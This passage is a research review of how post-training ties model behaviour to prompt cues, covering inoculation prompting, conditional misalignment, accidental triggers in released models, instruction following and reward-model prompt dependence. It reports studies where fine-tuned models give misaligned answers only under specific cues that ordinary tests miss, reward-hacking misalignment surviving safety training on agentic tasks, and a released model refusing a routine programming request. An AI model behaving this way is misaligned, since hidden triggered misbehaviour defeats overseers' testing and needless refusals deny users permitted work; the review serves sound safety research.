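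A fixed prompt can become a trigger, but it doesn't have to. In the Spanish setup, unlike the others, training with an irrelevant prompt failed to suppress the traits. The model still used Spanish and capitals almost all the time on new maths problems, and on ordinary chat requests the traits spread *more* after training with an irrelevant prompt than with the usual one. Nobody has a good explanation for this.

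Two of the setups, insecure code and reward hacking, weaken the previous section's argument that a bland system prompt has too few distinctive features for a trained preference to become tied to it. Both can produce emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. This misalignment fell substantially when the model was trained under Qwen's default system prompt, which introduces it as a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud, and tested under "You are a helpful assistant". If a model behaves differently under two prompts this similar, few prompts are too bland to serve as a cue.

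The evidence has limits. Riché and Warncke used fairly weak models and narrow datasets, trained each condition with a single random seed, and often studied traits that rise and fall together. In the medical setup, they measured the narrow trait on the training questions and the misalignment on new ones, so the narrow trait had a much easier test. Some of the inoculation prompts also described exactly the behaviour in the training data. A model that already behaves that way has little left to learn, so training will change it little under any prompt. Irrelevant prompts are better evidence for conditionalization than inoculation prompts because they avoid this problem.

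### Thousands of rephrasings

If a fixed prompt has become a trigger for the trained behaviour, training with varied prompts should weaken the link. Riché and Warncke replaced each fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rephrasings or, for small datasets, with enough that each was used at most twice. In two pairs of traits, French with capitals and poetic with sceptical, a single prompt had almost entirely suppressed the wanted trait. Rephrasing restored it and kept the unwanted one low. In most other setups, the unwanted trait returned too, as expected if a shared dependence on the prompt had suppressed both.

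*PrAg-PO* (2026) proposes an explanation for why varying the prompt template helps in reinforcement learning on maths problems. Each update has a part common to all templates and a part specific to the template in use. Both parts accumulate when training uses a single template, but with many templates the specific parts point in different directions and partly cancel, while the common part keeps growing.

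By the same reasoning, rephrasing a request doesn't remove every possible cue. Every version still has the same meaning, and that meaning can become the cue. The versions also share the markers that open and close a system prompt. Riché and Warncke warn that a model trained with varied system prompts can still show the effect when tested without one.

Rephrasing also makes a prompt-specific preference more general, which helps only if the developer wants the behaviour everywhere. A newer method gives the wanted and unwanted traits different contexts. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) used SFT data in which 95% of examples showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait and 5% showed only the wanted one. They put the 5% under varied prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait, repeated those examples until they made up a quarter of training, and kept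 the inoculation prompt on the rest.

The models kept more of the wanted trait than under ordinary inoculation, and on average less of the unwanted trait leaked into other prompts. These results covered six pairs of traits and models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, with three seeds each. A control run that used the same examples equally often, but put the inoculation prompt on all of them, did worse on both measures. Only the prompts differed, so they must account for the gap. The method depends on careful sorting, because leakage rose substantially when examples with the unwanted trait ended up in the clean set.

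### Behaviour that appears only with a cue

Conditionalization matters for testing because a behaviour can be absent under every prompt a developer tries and still appear under others. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with SFT on recipes. The fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient and all the others were harmless. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions, including one about how to make a quick buck. When asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. It gave misaligned answers to a user bored on a fishing trip 8.7% of the time, but never to a user bored on a road trip.

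A second experiment trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat. Without a system prompt, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture, even at 90% insecure code. The researchers then added a system prompt that asked for the answer inside a Python string, which resembles the coding data. With this prompt, models trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22% of the time for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4.1. At 90% insecure code, the rates were 25% and 43%.

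These results fit the point about mixed data. In earlier work, GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 65% of the time on prompts that evoked coding. Training in a single context therefore produced both a general shift and a larger one specific to that context. Adding a small amount of chat data removed nearly all of the general shift but left much of the context-specific one. Dubiński and colleagues describe fine-tuning as the sum of an unconditional and a conditional component. A developer who adds preference data under a fixed prompt to a large and varied training mix should expect something closer to the result with chat data, where most of the remaining shift was specific to the context.

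Training on harmless data *after* the insecure code worked better than mixing the two, leaving a much weaker trigger. After 10,000 helpful chat examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt, about ten times the rate without it. This difference appeared mainly on two of the eight questions.

A cue also formed when the wording of the prompts varied. In another dataset, users asked in many different ways for insecure code for teaching purposes. After training on it, GPT-4.1 behaved well on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question was framed as material for a class. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

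### Accidental cues in released models

Researchers built all of these cues into their data or knew where to look for them. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for unintended cues. Developers assemble post-training data from separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, and each chunk tends to have its own style of prompt. A model can then learn to choose its behaviour based on the prompt's style.

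Their search tool generates prompts from combinations of features, scores the answers against a description of a failure, and concentrates on the features that produce the most failures. It found misplaced behaviour in every model they tried, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. GPT-5.1 answered a list of everyday plans for different kinds of weather with Python code, apparently because the list repeated the word "if". Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers. Because the tool deliberately searches for failures, these results don't indicate how often ordinary users encounter such failures.

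Such a cue can be arbitrary. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It wrongly disputed the sum in all 20 trials of "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and in none of the 20 trials of "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Murray and colleagues found no pattern in syntax or formatting that distinguished the wordings that caused the error.

Nobody outside the companies can check what in the training data caused this. Tülu 3's training data is public, so Murray and colleagues could trace several of the model's failures to their source. The model tends to write unrequested code when a prompt uses formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its SFT data, and 85% of those uses come from one coding dataset. The data also has about 250 examples in which a question contains a false premise about an invention, such as when James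 Watt invented the airplane, and the response corrects it. The trained model denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Such false denials became rarer when the researchers retrained models with fewer of these examples, or with added questions of the same form that had true premises. This is causal evidence that the examples contributed to the denials. Adding the true-premise questions works because the model can no longer use the question's format as a cue that the premise is false.

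Extra context also weakened the learned links. When ten examples of the model contradicting a user preceded the invention question, the model wrongly denied true facts less often than with no examples. If it had been following what the examples demonstrated, it would have denied them more often. Adding any text probably weakens the links by making the prompt less like the short questions in the training data.

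### Why this is also a fault in sensitivity

Conditionalization may not protect steerability, even though the model still behaves normally under most prompts, because the cue can trigger the trained behaviour even in an instruction that forbids it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that includes answers matching Hitler's biography, under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When asked for its name in the format used by those examples, the model almost never answered "Hitler" without a system prompt and nearly always did with the training prompt. It also gave that answer at a substantial rate under the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

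An instruction and its opposite led to the same behaviour because they shared most of their words. This is low steerability combined with high paraphrase sensitivity, since small changes of wording can switch the behaviour on or off. However, the rate of the behaviour under "When roleplaying, be funny!" ranged from 0% to 90% between training runs, and a model trained with a second inoculation prompt reacted only to near copies of that prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) likewise finds that negating the training prompt often still brings out the misaligned behaviour, though the extent varies widely between runs.

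The strongest evidence against a pure trigger account comes from *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with prompts that always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". When they changed the prompt to name the moves with the numbers 1 to 4, the models kept answering with the old words. If the old prompt were a trigger, changing it should have let the models follow the new instruction. When the researchers counted the old words as valid, success was nearly as high as in training, so the models could still solve the puzzle and were ignoring the renaming.

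Lin and colleagues conclude that a model learns to use the parts of a prompt that vary and to ignore the parts that never do. Their test doesn't quite rule out a trigger, since the rest of the Sokoban prompt stayed the same and could have acted as the cue. But it does show that training on a fixed prompt can teach a model to ignore an instruction, as the safety prompt in the template study also suggests. The researchers remedied this by varying what the instruction meant. They assigned random words to the four moves in each training example and stated the assignment in the prompt, and the models then followed new names for the moves far better. Rephrasing alone could not have taught them this, because every rephrasing would have given the moves the same names.

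### How far the results carry over to preference training

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from SFT. The penalized objective used in preference training does not depend on how the rise divides between $a$ and $g$, so it gives no reason to expect a different outcome. The experimental evidence on preference training is limited, but it suggests the same outcome.

The most direct test of DPO is in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* by Jia and Wu (2026). They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 8,000 multiple-choice questions in which the note "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the correct option. At test time, they moved the note to a wrong option. The model then scored that option's letter highest on 99% of questions after SFT, 81% after DPO with a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.05, and 62% after DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.1. Without the note, it scored the same letter highest on only 6% of questions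 after SFT or DPO with the lower $\beta$, and on 14% after DPO with the higher $\beta$, so a test without notes would reveal little of the dependence.

DPO can therefore tie a preference to an incidental feature, perhaps less tightly than SFT does. The comparison between the methods is loose because they used different learning rates and the measurement covers the scores of single letters, not finished answers. The note also differs from a constant system prompt in that it moves from option to option and indicates which one is right, so training rewards the model for using it. In the SFT models, the dependence survived a direct instruction to ignore the note. Qwen3 still followed it on 97% of questions, and Google's Gemma 2 followed it on all of them.

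Preference training does not reliably remove links between cues and behaviours that a model learned during SFT. Tülu 3's developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training: SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Murray and colleagues tracked three accidental links through these stages, including one that made the model give very short answers in Malay and Indonesian. The later stages strengthened some links and weakened others in no predictable pattern, but generally did not eliminate them.

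The evidence from reinforcement learning mostly concerns skills. Aissi and colleagues rewarded their game-playing agents for completing tasks under one prompt format. Success rose above 90% in that format for two of the models, but fell by roughly 30% when the same situations were presented in certain other formats. Training on all four formats made the results more even but lowered the highest success rates somewhat. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) reports a much smaller effect in a more recent model that handles images and text. Reinforcement learning with a single template lowered its robustness to other formats by 2.9 percentage points, and using several templates reduced the drop to 1.1 points.

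Reinforcement learning might produce weaker triggers because the model learns from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this with SFT by training GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers it had written under the inoculation prompt. When given that prompt again, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Prompts of similar or opposite meaning no longer triggered such answers. Training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not help.

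Dubiński and colleagues describe the closest case involving human-style preferences, which comes from Anthropic's research. MacDiarmid and colleagues took models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning and gave them RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tasks, where a model takes actions instead of just talking. The benefits of the preference training were largely limited to contexts like those of the training prompts. But agentic tasks differ from chat in much more than the prompt, so this is weaker evidence about fixed prompts than the irrelevant-prompt controls. None of these studies applied that control to preference training, which would mean running DPO or RLHF under a fixed prompt about Venus and then removing the prompt.

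## The view that post-training keeps or improves instruction following

A model that has only been pretrained is a poor assistant. If asked for a two-sentence summary, it may continue with another request, as if the prompt came from a list of exercises. Post-training, in the form that InstructGPT made standard, trains the model to follow the instruction instead.

SFT on general instructions, often called instruction tuning, can substantially improve instruction following by itself. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dancing in Chains*, trained LLaMA 7B to answer questions and write summaries from supplied passages, then instruction-tuned it. Its score for following open-ended instructions, graded by GPT-4, rose from 0.30 to 0.74.

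The third view is that the subsequent preference step preserves or adds to this gain. Its proponents can accept that one-sided comparisons damaged the models Dierking and colleagues trained, but reply that no developer builds an assistant that way.

### Scores after each stage

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) reports the model's scores after each stage of training, which makes it a good test of this view. One of its benchmarks, IFEval, consists of requests with instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The scores below are the percentage of requests on which the model followed every instruction, under a lenient check.

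| Model size | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| 70 billion | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| 405 billion | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |

The score rose at every step, including from SFT to DPO, and at every model size. We would expect it to fall from SFT to DPO if preference training generally eroded obedience to instructions.

But the preference data were very different from a fixed prompt. Of the 271,409 comparisons used for the 8B model, 96,212 (35%) came from sets built to teach precise instruction following, as did 23% of those used for the 70B model. To build one of these sets, Lambert and colleagues took requests with constraints and had GPT-4o relax one constraint in each, so that an answer to the relaxed request would violate the original constraint. Comparing such an answer with one that meets the constraint trains the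 model to follow the constraint. GPT-4o also rated answers in the general comparisons on instruction following, helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. The reinforcement learning stage then rewarded the model for satisfying constraints that a program could verify.

The worked example shows how training of this kind can strengthen a default and the response to instructions together. Suppose the comparisons that don't mention length still favour the long answer by a reward gap of 0.3, with $\beta = 0.1$, and a second batch made under "be brief" favours the short answer by the same gap. The first batch requires $a+g$ to rise by 3, as before. The second requires the log-odds of a long answer under "be brief" to fall by 3, from −2 to −5. Both can hold only if

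$$3 - b = -5, \qquad \text{so } b = 8$$

The response to instructions has gone from 2 to 8. The model now writes a long answer 95% of the time under the training prompt when nobody mentions length, and less than 1% of the time when told to be brief. On other prompts, too, "be brief" works more than 99% of the time, however the rise divides between $a$ and $g$. (The toy model assumes that a response to instructions learned on some prompts applies on all of them, which a real network may not manage.)

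Tülu 3 shows that preference training can improve instruction following when the comparisons reward it. It is weak evidence about preference data without such comparisons. Some of the improvement may also come from practice for the test, because the developers drew the constraints for their training data from IFEval's own types. The 70B model, trained on a mix that left out one of the instruction-following sets, gained only half a point from DPO, although it also started 9 points higher than the 8B model and had less room to improve.

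### Rewording a single instruction

Choi's study looks like better support for the third view, since it did use a fixed prompt. The raw scores for the smallest Qwen3 model clearly show the drop in paraphrase sensitivity described earlier. The model ranked search results under ten wordings of the same instruction. Before SFT, its ranking quality ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the wording. After SFT under the shorter of the two training instructions, the range was 0.48 to 0.55, so the model had become better at the task and much less sensitive to the wording.

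At 8 billion parameters, there was less variation to reduce. The standard deviation across wordings was already 0.0126 before SFT, compared with 0.0905 for the smallest model. It fell to 0.0086 after training under a short instruction and rose to 0.0189 after training under a longer one that spelled out what counts as relevant. Choi could not distinguish either change from zero, but the difference between the two trained models was reliable, and training under a third instruction produced nearly the same difference from the short one. Google's Gemma 2 9B showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not reliable, and Mistral 7B did not show one in that direction. The wording of a fixed training prompt can therefore affect how much a trained model's results vary across wordings, at least in some models.

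Whether sensitivity rose after SFT also depended on the scoring method. When Choi scored the answers the 8B model wrote on a product-search task, sensitivity seemed to rise, from 0.0121 to 0.0141 or 0.0171 depending on the training instruction. When Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two permitted labels, sensitivity went from 0.0136 to 0.0119 or 0.0138. Malformed answers can't explain the disagreement, because the model wrote a valid label more than 99% of the time. All these differences amount to half a percentage point of accuracy or less, so neither result is strong evidence.

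Other evidence suggests that instruction tuning can instead make models more sensitive to paraphrase. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five base models on three instruction datasets, varying the weights of prompt and answer tokens in the SFT loss. They then measured how each model reacted to misspellings, rewordings and format changes that kept the intent of a request. The usual loss, which counts only the answer tokens, produced the least sensitive model in just 1 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. It often left a model *more* sensitive than its base, including Llama 3 8B on all three datasets. Giving the answer tokens less weight consistently reduced sensitivity.

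The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Choi took instruction-tuned models, trained them further on one task and tested them on that task, while Chatterjee and colleagues started from base models and tested them on general requests. A base model's output may also change little when a request is reworded simply because the model hardly responds to requests at all.

A model that ignores its instructions can still give consistent answers, so neither study measures steerability. Suppose a model writes 90, 100 and 110 words under three wordings of "be brief", and 390, 400 and 410 under three wordings of "be detailed". Its answers vary by about 10 words within each instruction and by 300 between them. After further training, it writes 395, 400 and 405 words under either set of wordings. Paraphrase sensitivity has halved, which counts as an improvement by Choi's measure, but steerability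 has fallen to zero. To detect this loss, Choi would have needed to give the trained model an instruction with a different meaning, such as to accept any passage on the same topic as the query, and check whether its judgments changed.

### Obedience after reasoning training

Critics of the third view can point to reasoning training, which seems to make models worse at following instructions. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such models still follow instructions while solving mathematics problems, using a benchmark called MathIF. Each of its 420 problems has one to three constraints that a program can check, such as answering in Chinese or avoiding commas. The best of the 23 models tested, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints on 51% of the problems.

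A model with a low score may have scored just as low before training, so the researchers also trained four Qwen2.5 models themselves. For SFT, they used about 18,000 worked solutions written by a larger reasoning model. For reinforcement learning, they rewarded correct answers, and one version added a small bonus for marking the reasoning as separate from the answer. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each model met every constraint.

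| Starting model | Before | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL alone | RL with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 | 8.1 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

(RL is reinforcement learning.)

Nearly every entry is lower than the model's starting score, but only Qwen2.5-7B started high enough to drop by much. It met the constraints on 67 of the 420 problems at the start and on 33 after SFT. The other three models started at a tenth of the problems or fewer, and their scores never fell by more than nine problems.

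These runs used no comparisons between answers, so the losses came from SFT and reinforcement learning on checkable results, not from preference training. The losses are still relevant because the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. That makes the prompts fixed with respect to format, in the sense used here, and the models became worse at following format instructions.

There is a competing explanation, though, which is that long reasoning puts a lot of text between the instruction and the answer. Fu and colleagues continued reinforcement learning on a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, using the same problems and the same kind of reward each time, and varied only the maximum length of its responses. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the share of problems on which it met every constraint rose from 17% to 19%. With a limit of 8,000, it fell to 14%. If the absence of instructions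 about format were the whole cause, the limit should have made no difference. (The short limit had its own price, since average accuracy on mathematics fell from 36% to 29%.)

In a second experiment, which involved no training, the researchers repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. Qwen3-32B then met every constraint on 59% of the problems, up from 44%, but its correct solutions fell from 70% to 64%. The model therefore still had much of the instruction-following ability that had appeared to be missing, and a reminder was enough to bring it out. IFEval scores rose slightly at every model size after the reinforcement learning in Tülu 3, which rewarded satisfied constraints as well as correct mathematics. Instruction following seems to depend more on what the reward covers than on whether a model goes through reinforcement learning.

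### Reliance on text in the prompt

A user can also steer a model with information, by pasting in a document that the answer should come from. Several studies find that post-training weakens this effect of the prompt $x$ on the answer.

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tracked Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B through SFT on three popular instruction datasets. At intervals, they asked the models questions about passages that contradicted what the models had already learned. For every model and dataset, reliance on the passage rose and then fell. On a set of fictional world events, Llama 2 gave the passage's answer 40% of the time before SFT and almost 90% early in SFT, before the rate declined. Scores on standard benchmarks kept improving long after the decline began, so a developer watching only those scores would have missed it.

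One of their tests comes close to measuring steerability. The model had to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with a phrase ending in "heavy" instead of the familiar "fonder". Llama 2's success rate rose from about 40% before SFT to a peak of 70%, then fell as training continued. The peak came well before the end of the first pass through the data, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely cause of the decline.

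Goyal and colleagues trace the decline to examples in which the supplied text is redundant. For example, a model can answer from memory which country Lionel Messi plays for, even if the question comes with an overview of his career. Early in training, the loss is highest on examples that the model can't answer without the text, so the updates teach it to use the text. After that, most of the remaining loss comes from the redundant examples, and the model can reduce it further by relying on memory. For a simplified one-layer model, the researchers prove that the passage's answer is strongest relative to the remembered one after the first training step, and weaker both before that step and after the second.

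An experiment supports this explanation. When the model was trained without the quarter of the examples whose answers were easiest for it to predict without the text, its reliance on the text barely fell. The Sokoban study found something similar, in that models learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never varied. Here the text did vary, but the model still learned to rely on it less because it often made no difference to the right answer.

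Adding contrary examples helped only on tests that resembled them. The researchers added passages to one dataset, with names swapped to make the facts false. The model then relied more on false biographies, but it was no more likely to finish a famous quotation the wrong way. Its accuracy on ordinary reading comprehension also fell from 76% to 62%.

All of this evidence comes from SFT. The other main study of lost reliance on context, *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), tested whether models could retrieve a sentence hidden in a long irrelevant text. It compared eight open base models with their official chat versions, and most chat versions did worse. But Meta's Llama 2 chat models, for example, had been through both SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

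Most of the deficit disappeared when Wang and colleagues removed the chat template, the markers that show which text is the user's and which the assistant's. Llama 2 13B retrieved 92% of the key words with the template and 96% without it, and some chat models did better than their base models once the template was removed. The models still had the ability, but the template suppressed it. The template is as fixed as a prompt can be, since it surrounds every example in chat training. The result therefore fits the second view rather well, because the models learned to pay less attention to the user's text when the familiar markers were present.

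Wu and colleagues also found that their SFT on general instructions made summaries and written-out answers less faithful to the supplied text, lowering the faithfulness score from 0.82 to 0.55. Short answers became less faithful as well as long ones, so greater length doesn't account for the whole drop.

They also ran the training in the opposite order, and the result is the strongest evidence against the third view. They took Vicuna 7B, a chat model that already followed instructions, and applied SFT on three kinds of task, each with a single fixed instruction: extracting an answer from passages, answering in full sentences, and summarizing. The model became more faithful to the text, but its score for following general instructions fell by 38%. Much of this drop came from its answers becoming shorter, but the score still fell by 22% among answers that had grown by no more than ten tokens.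 So although Choi's fixed-instruction models became steadier on the task they were trained on, training under a few fixed instructions can also make a model worse at following other instructions.

### Losses from the preference stage itself

Excluding the SFT and reasoning results leaves few losses that could be due to preference training. Chatterjee and colleagues applied DPO to their fine-tuned models, using about 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. Of the 15 models trained with the usual SFT loss, 12 improved on an average of five benchmarks. The other three got worse: two versions of Mistral 7B fell by about 6 points, and a version of Llama 3 8B fell from 45 to 29. However, only one of the five benchmarks was IFEval, and the others covered knowledge, reasoning and conversation, so these averages are a rough measure of instruction following.

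UltraFeedback's prompts also vary, combining questions and task instructions from several sources. This variety may partly explain why training on it works. Lambert and colleagues expanded the dataset from 64,000 comparisons to 383,000 by pairing more answers to the same prompts, and average performance stayed about the same. But adding comparisons on new prompts improved performance.

Preference training can restore a model's reliance on supplied text if the comparisons reward answers that use the text. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) tests several ways to make a model rely on the documents it retrieves, including Context-DPO, a form of DPO that trains for this directly. With Llama 3.1 8B, Context-DPO raised the rate of exact answers to questions about a false passage from 49% to 77%, and from 23% to 68% when the passage contained several false facts. Accuracy on ordinary reading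 comprehension hardly changed (46.0% before and 45.8% after), whereas Goyal and colleagues saw a large drop when they added false passages to SFT. With Qwen3-8B, scores on every test were almost the same before and after Context-DPO. The training probably failed to change the model much, so this result is only weak evidence against the method.

The clearest damage from preference training is still the loss of steerability that Dierking and colleagues measured after DPO and reinforcement learning. Their comparisons never included an instruction about which side to take, while Tülu 3's included tens of thousands in which the better response depended on an instruction. Both results can therefore be right, and a developer's data will usually fall between these two datasets.

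## Whether the learned preference depends on the prompt at all

If a model trained on comparisons that favour long answers comes to prefer them everywhere, its preference is prompt-free, meaning that it favours the same answer by the same margin whatever the prompt. To prefer long answers only on the training prompt, or to follow instructions about length, the model must take the prompt into account when it ranks two answers.

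Splitting an answer's score into parts makes it easier to see what each test can detect:

$$r(x,y) = c(x) + s(y) + m(x,y)$$

Here $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt and reflects the fact that some questions get high scores whatever the reply. $s(y)$ depends only on the answer and covers qualities such as length and polish. $m(x,y)$ measures how well this answer suits this prompt. A preference that ignores the prompt is a difference in $s$, so following an instruction requires $m$. The same split applies to a reward model's scores and to the reward implied by a DPO-trained model, $\beta\, g_{\pi_\theta}(x,y)$.

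### Why the loss can fall without the prompt

Preference training compares two answers to the same prompt, so $c(x)$ cancels and the gap between the scores is the difference in $s$ plus the difference in $m$. The loss falls when this sum grows, whether the increase comes from $s$ or $m$.

In most datasets, a model could fit the labels using $s$ alone. As Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out, there are vastly more possible answers than comparisons in any dataset, so almost every pair of answers is unique. A model that saw only the answers could in principle memorize which one won each time. It would fail only if the same two answers also appeared under another prompt with the opposite label. A scorer that ignores the prompt must give such a pair the same gap $d$ both times, so its average loss is

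$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)\big]$$

This loss is lowest at $d=0$, where it equals 0.693, the same as assigning equal probability to both responses. Ordinary preference data rarely contains reversed pairs like these.

The model can also lower the loss without memorizing anything, by learning any consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers. If the longer answer wins 80% of the time, a scorer that uses only which answer is longer can reduce the average loss from 0.693 to 0.500. This also weakens the training signal for using the prompt, because a pair affects training less as the gap between its two scores widens. When the chosen answer scores 4 higher, the pair has only 4% of the effect it had at a gap of zero, so if length produced that gap, the model will learn little more from the pair.

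### Removing part of the prompt

One way to find out whether training uses part of a prompt is to delete that part and train again. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did this in *MDPO* with Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, where the image is part of the prompt. They used DPO to train one copy on 10,000 comparisons whose labels depended on both the image and the question, and another on the same comparisons with every image removed. The two copies scored about the same on MMHalBench, a set of questions about images on which GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6. If anything, the copy trained without images did slightly better.

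This result is less conclusive than it looks, because DPO with images had only raised Bunny's score from 2.11 to 2.28. Two training runs that both do little will end up with similar scores whether or not they use the images. The remedy Wang and colleagues tried is more informative. They added a loss that holds the answer fixed and contrasts two images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, g_{\pi_\theta}(v,q,y_c) - \beta\, g_{\pi_\theta}(v',q,y_c)\big)$$

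Here $q$ is the question, $v$ the original image, $v'$ a randomly cropped version that has lost much of the relevant detail, and $y_c$ the chosen answer. Because the answer is the same on both sides, the term $s(y_c)$ cancels, so the loss can fall only if the probability of the answer comes to depend on the image. (The formula is not an exact consequence of the theory behind DPO, because the $Z$ terms don't cancel between two prompts and the loss simply leaves them out.)

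The full method also includes an anchor, a term that discourages training from making the chosen answer less likely.

| Training | MMHalBench score | Answers with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% |
| DPO with anchor | 2.36 | 53% |
| DPO with conditional loss | 2.50 | 48% |
| DPO with both | 2.96 | 42% |

(All results are for Bunny. A hallucination is a claim that the image does not support.)

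The model learned much more from the same comparisons once the loss required it to use the image. The largest gain was on questions with a false premise about the image, where the score rose from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17 with the full method. A model that ignores the image cannot tell that such a premise is false. The gain was smaller for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, whose score rose from 2.14 to 2.39. On another test, Bunny's descriptions covered 67% of the objects in the images with the full method, compared with 74% with DPO, so some of the drop in hallucinations may come from the model claiming less.

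The experiment shows that DPO can leave an informative part of the prompt, the image, nearly unused. Because an image supplies information rather than an instruction, the experiment doesn't directly show that DPO would do the same with an instruction like "be brief".

### Swapping in unrelated prompts

Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model with leading benchmark scores, by changing the prompt while keeping the two answers the same. Using pairs from two of the datasets the model was trained on, they measured the gap between its scores for the chosen and rejected answers, first under the original prompt and then under randomly chosen other prompts. The gaps under the substituted prompts still centred on their original values.

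The test measures only the gap between two answers' scores, so it doesn't show that the reward model ignores the prompt. Suppose two answers about insomnia score 8 and 6 under their own prompt, and 1 and −1 under a question about income tax. Both scores fall by 7 because the answers are off topic, but the gap is still 2. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, note that tests based on gaps cancel any shift that the two answers share. When they scored single answers under right and wrong prompts, the fit between an answer and its own prompt was the largest component of the score, 4 to 18 times as large as the effect of which answer was being scored. For ArmoRM, one of the reward models tested, a wrong prompt lowered an answer's score by 3.6 standard deviations.

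Reward models' scores therefore do depend on the prompt, at least enough to separate on-topic answers from off-topic ones. But both answers in a preference pair are usually on topic, and preference training uses only the difference between their scores. The finding of Mao and colleagues still matters because that difference was largely independent of the prompt.

Random prompts are also a lenient test. If the prompt is a tax question and both answers are about insomnia, neither answer helps, so a model that still prefers the better-written one hasn't clearly made a mistake. The substitute prompts were ordinary requests too, so the result doesn't rule out that the preference depends on something all such prompts share, as the second view predicts.

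A reward model seems to learn less about how well an answer fits its prompt when its labels record only which answer won than when they rate helpfulness on a scale. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models, built on Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, on the same 6,667 pairs with different labels. After training on plain comparisons, pairing an answer with the wrong prompt lowered its score by about 2.0 standard deviations. After training on graded helpfulness ratings, the drop was about 2.8. When the researchers reduced those ratings to 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the rejected one, the drop shrank to 1.95.

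### Separating the two parts of the reward

Mao and colleagues split each reward into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part, roughly $s$ and $m$, to measure how much of a gap is prompt-free.

The obvious estimate of the prompt-free gap is the average gap over many prompts, but a single extreme value can distort it. Suppose answer A beats answer B by 20 points under one prompt and loses by 1 point under nine others. The average gap is 1.1 points in A's favour, although the model prefers B under nine prompts out of ten. Mao and colleagues instead look for the constant $d$ that makes the remaining preferences balance out:

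$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - d\big)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The average weights each prompt by how likely it is to have produced these two answers. Since the left side falls steadily as $d$ rises, a simple search finds the solution. In the example, with equal weights, $d$ is about −0.78, which correctly indicates an overall preference for B.

They then used this estimate to choose training data. At each step, the reward model trains only on pairs with small prompt-free gaps, and the others return to the pool, where they can be reconsidered a limited number of times. If a pair has a large prompt-free gap in favour of the chosen answer, the model can already rank it correctly without the prompt, so further training on it would mostly reinforce ranking answers without using the prompt.

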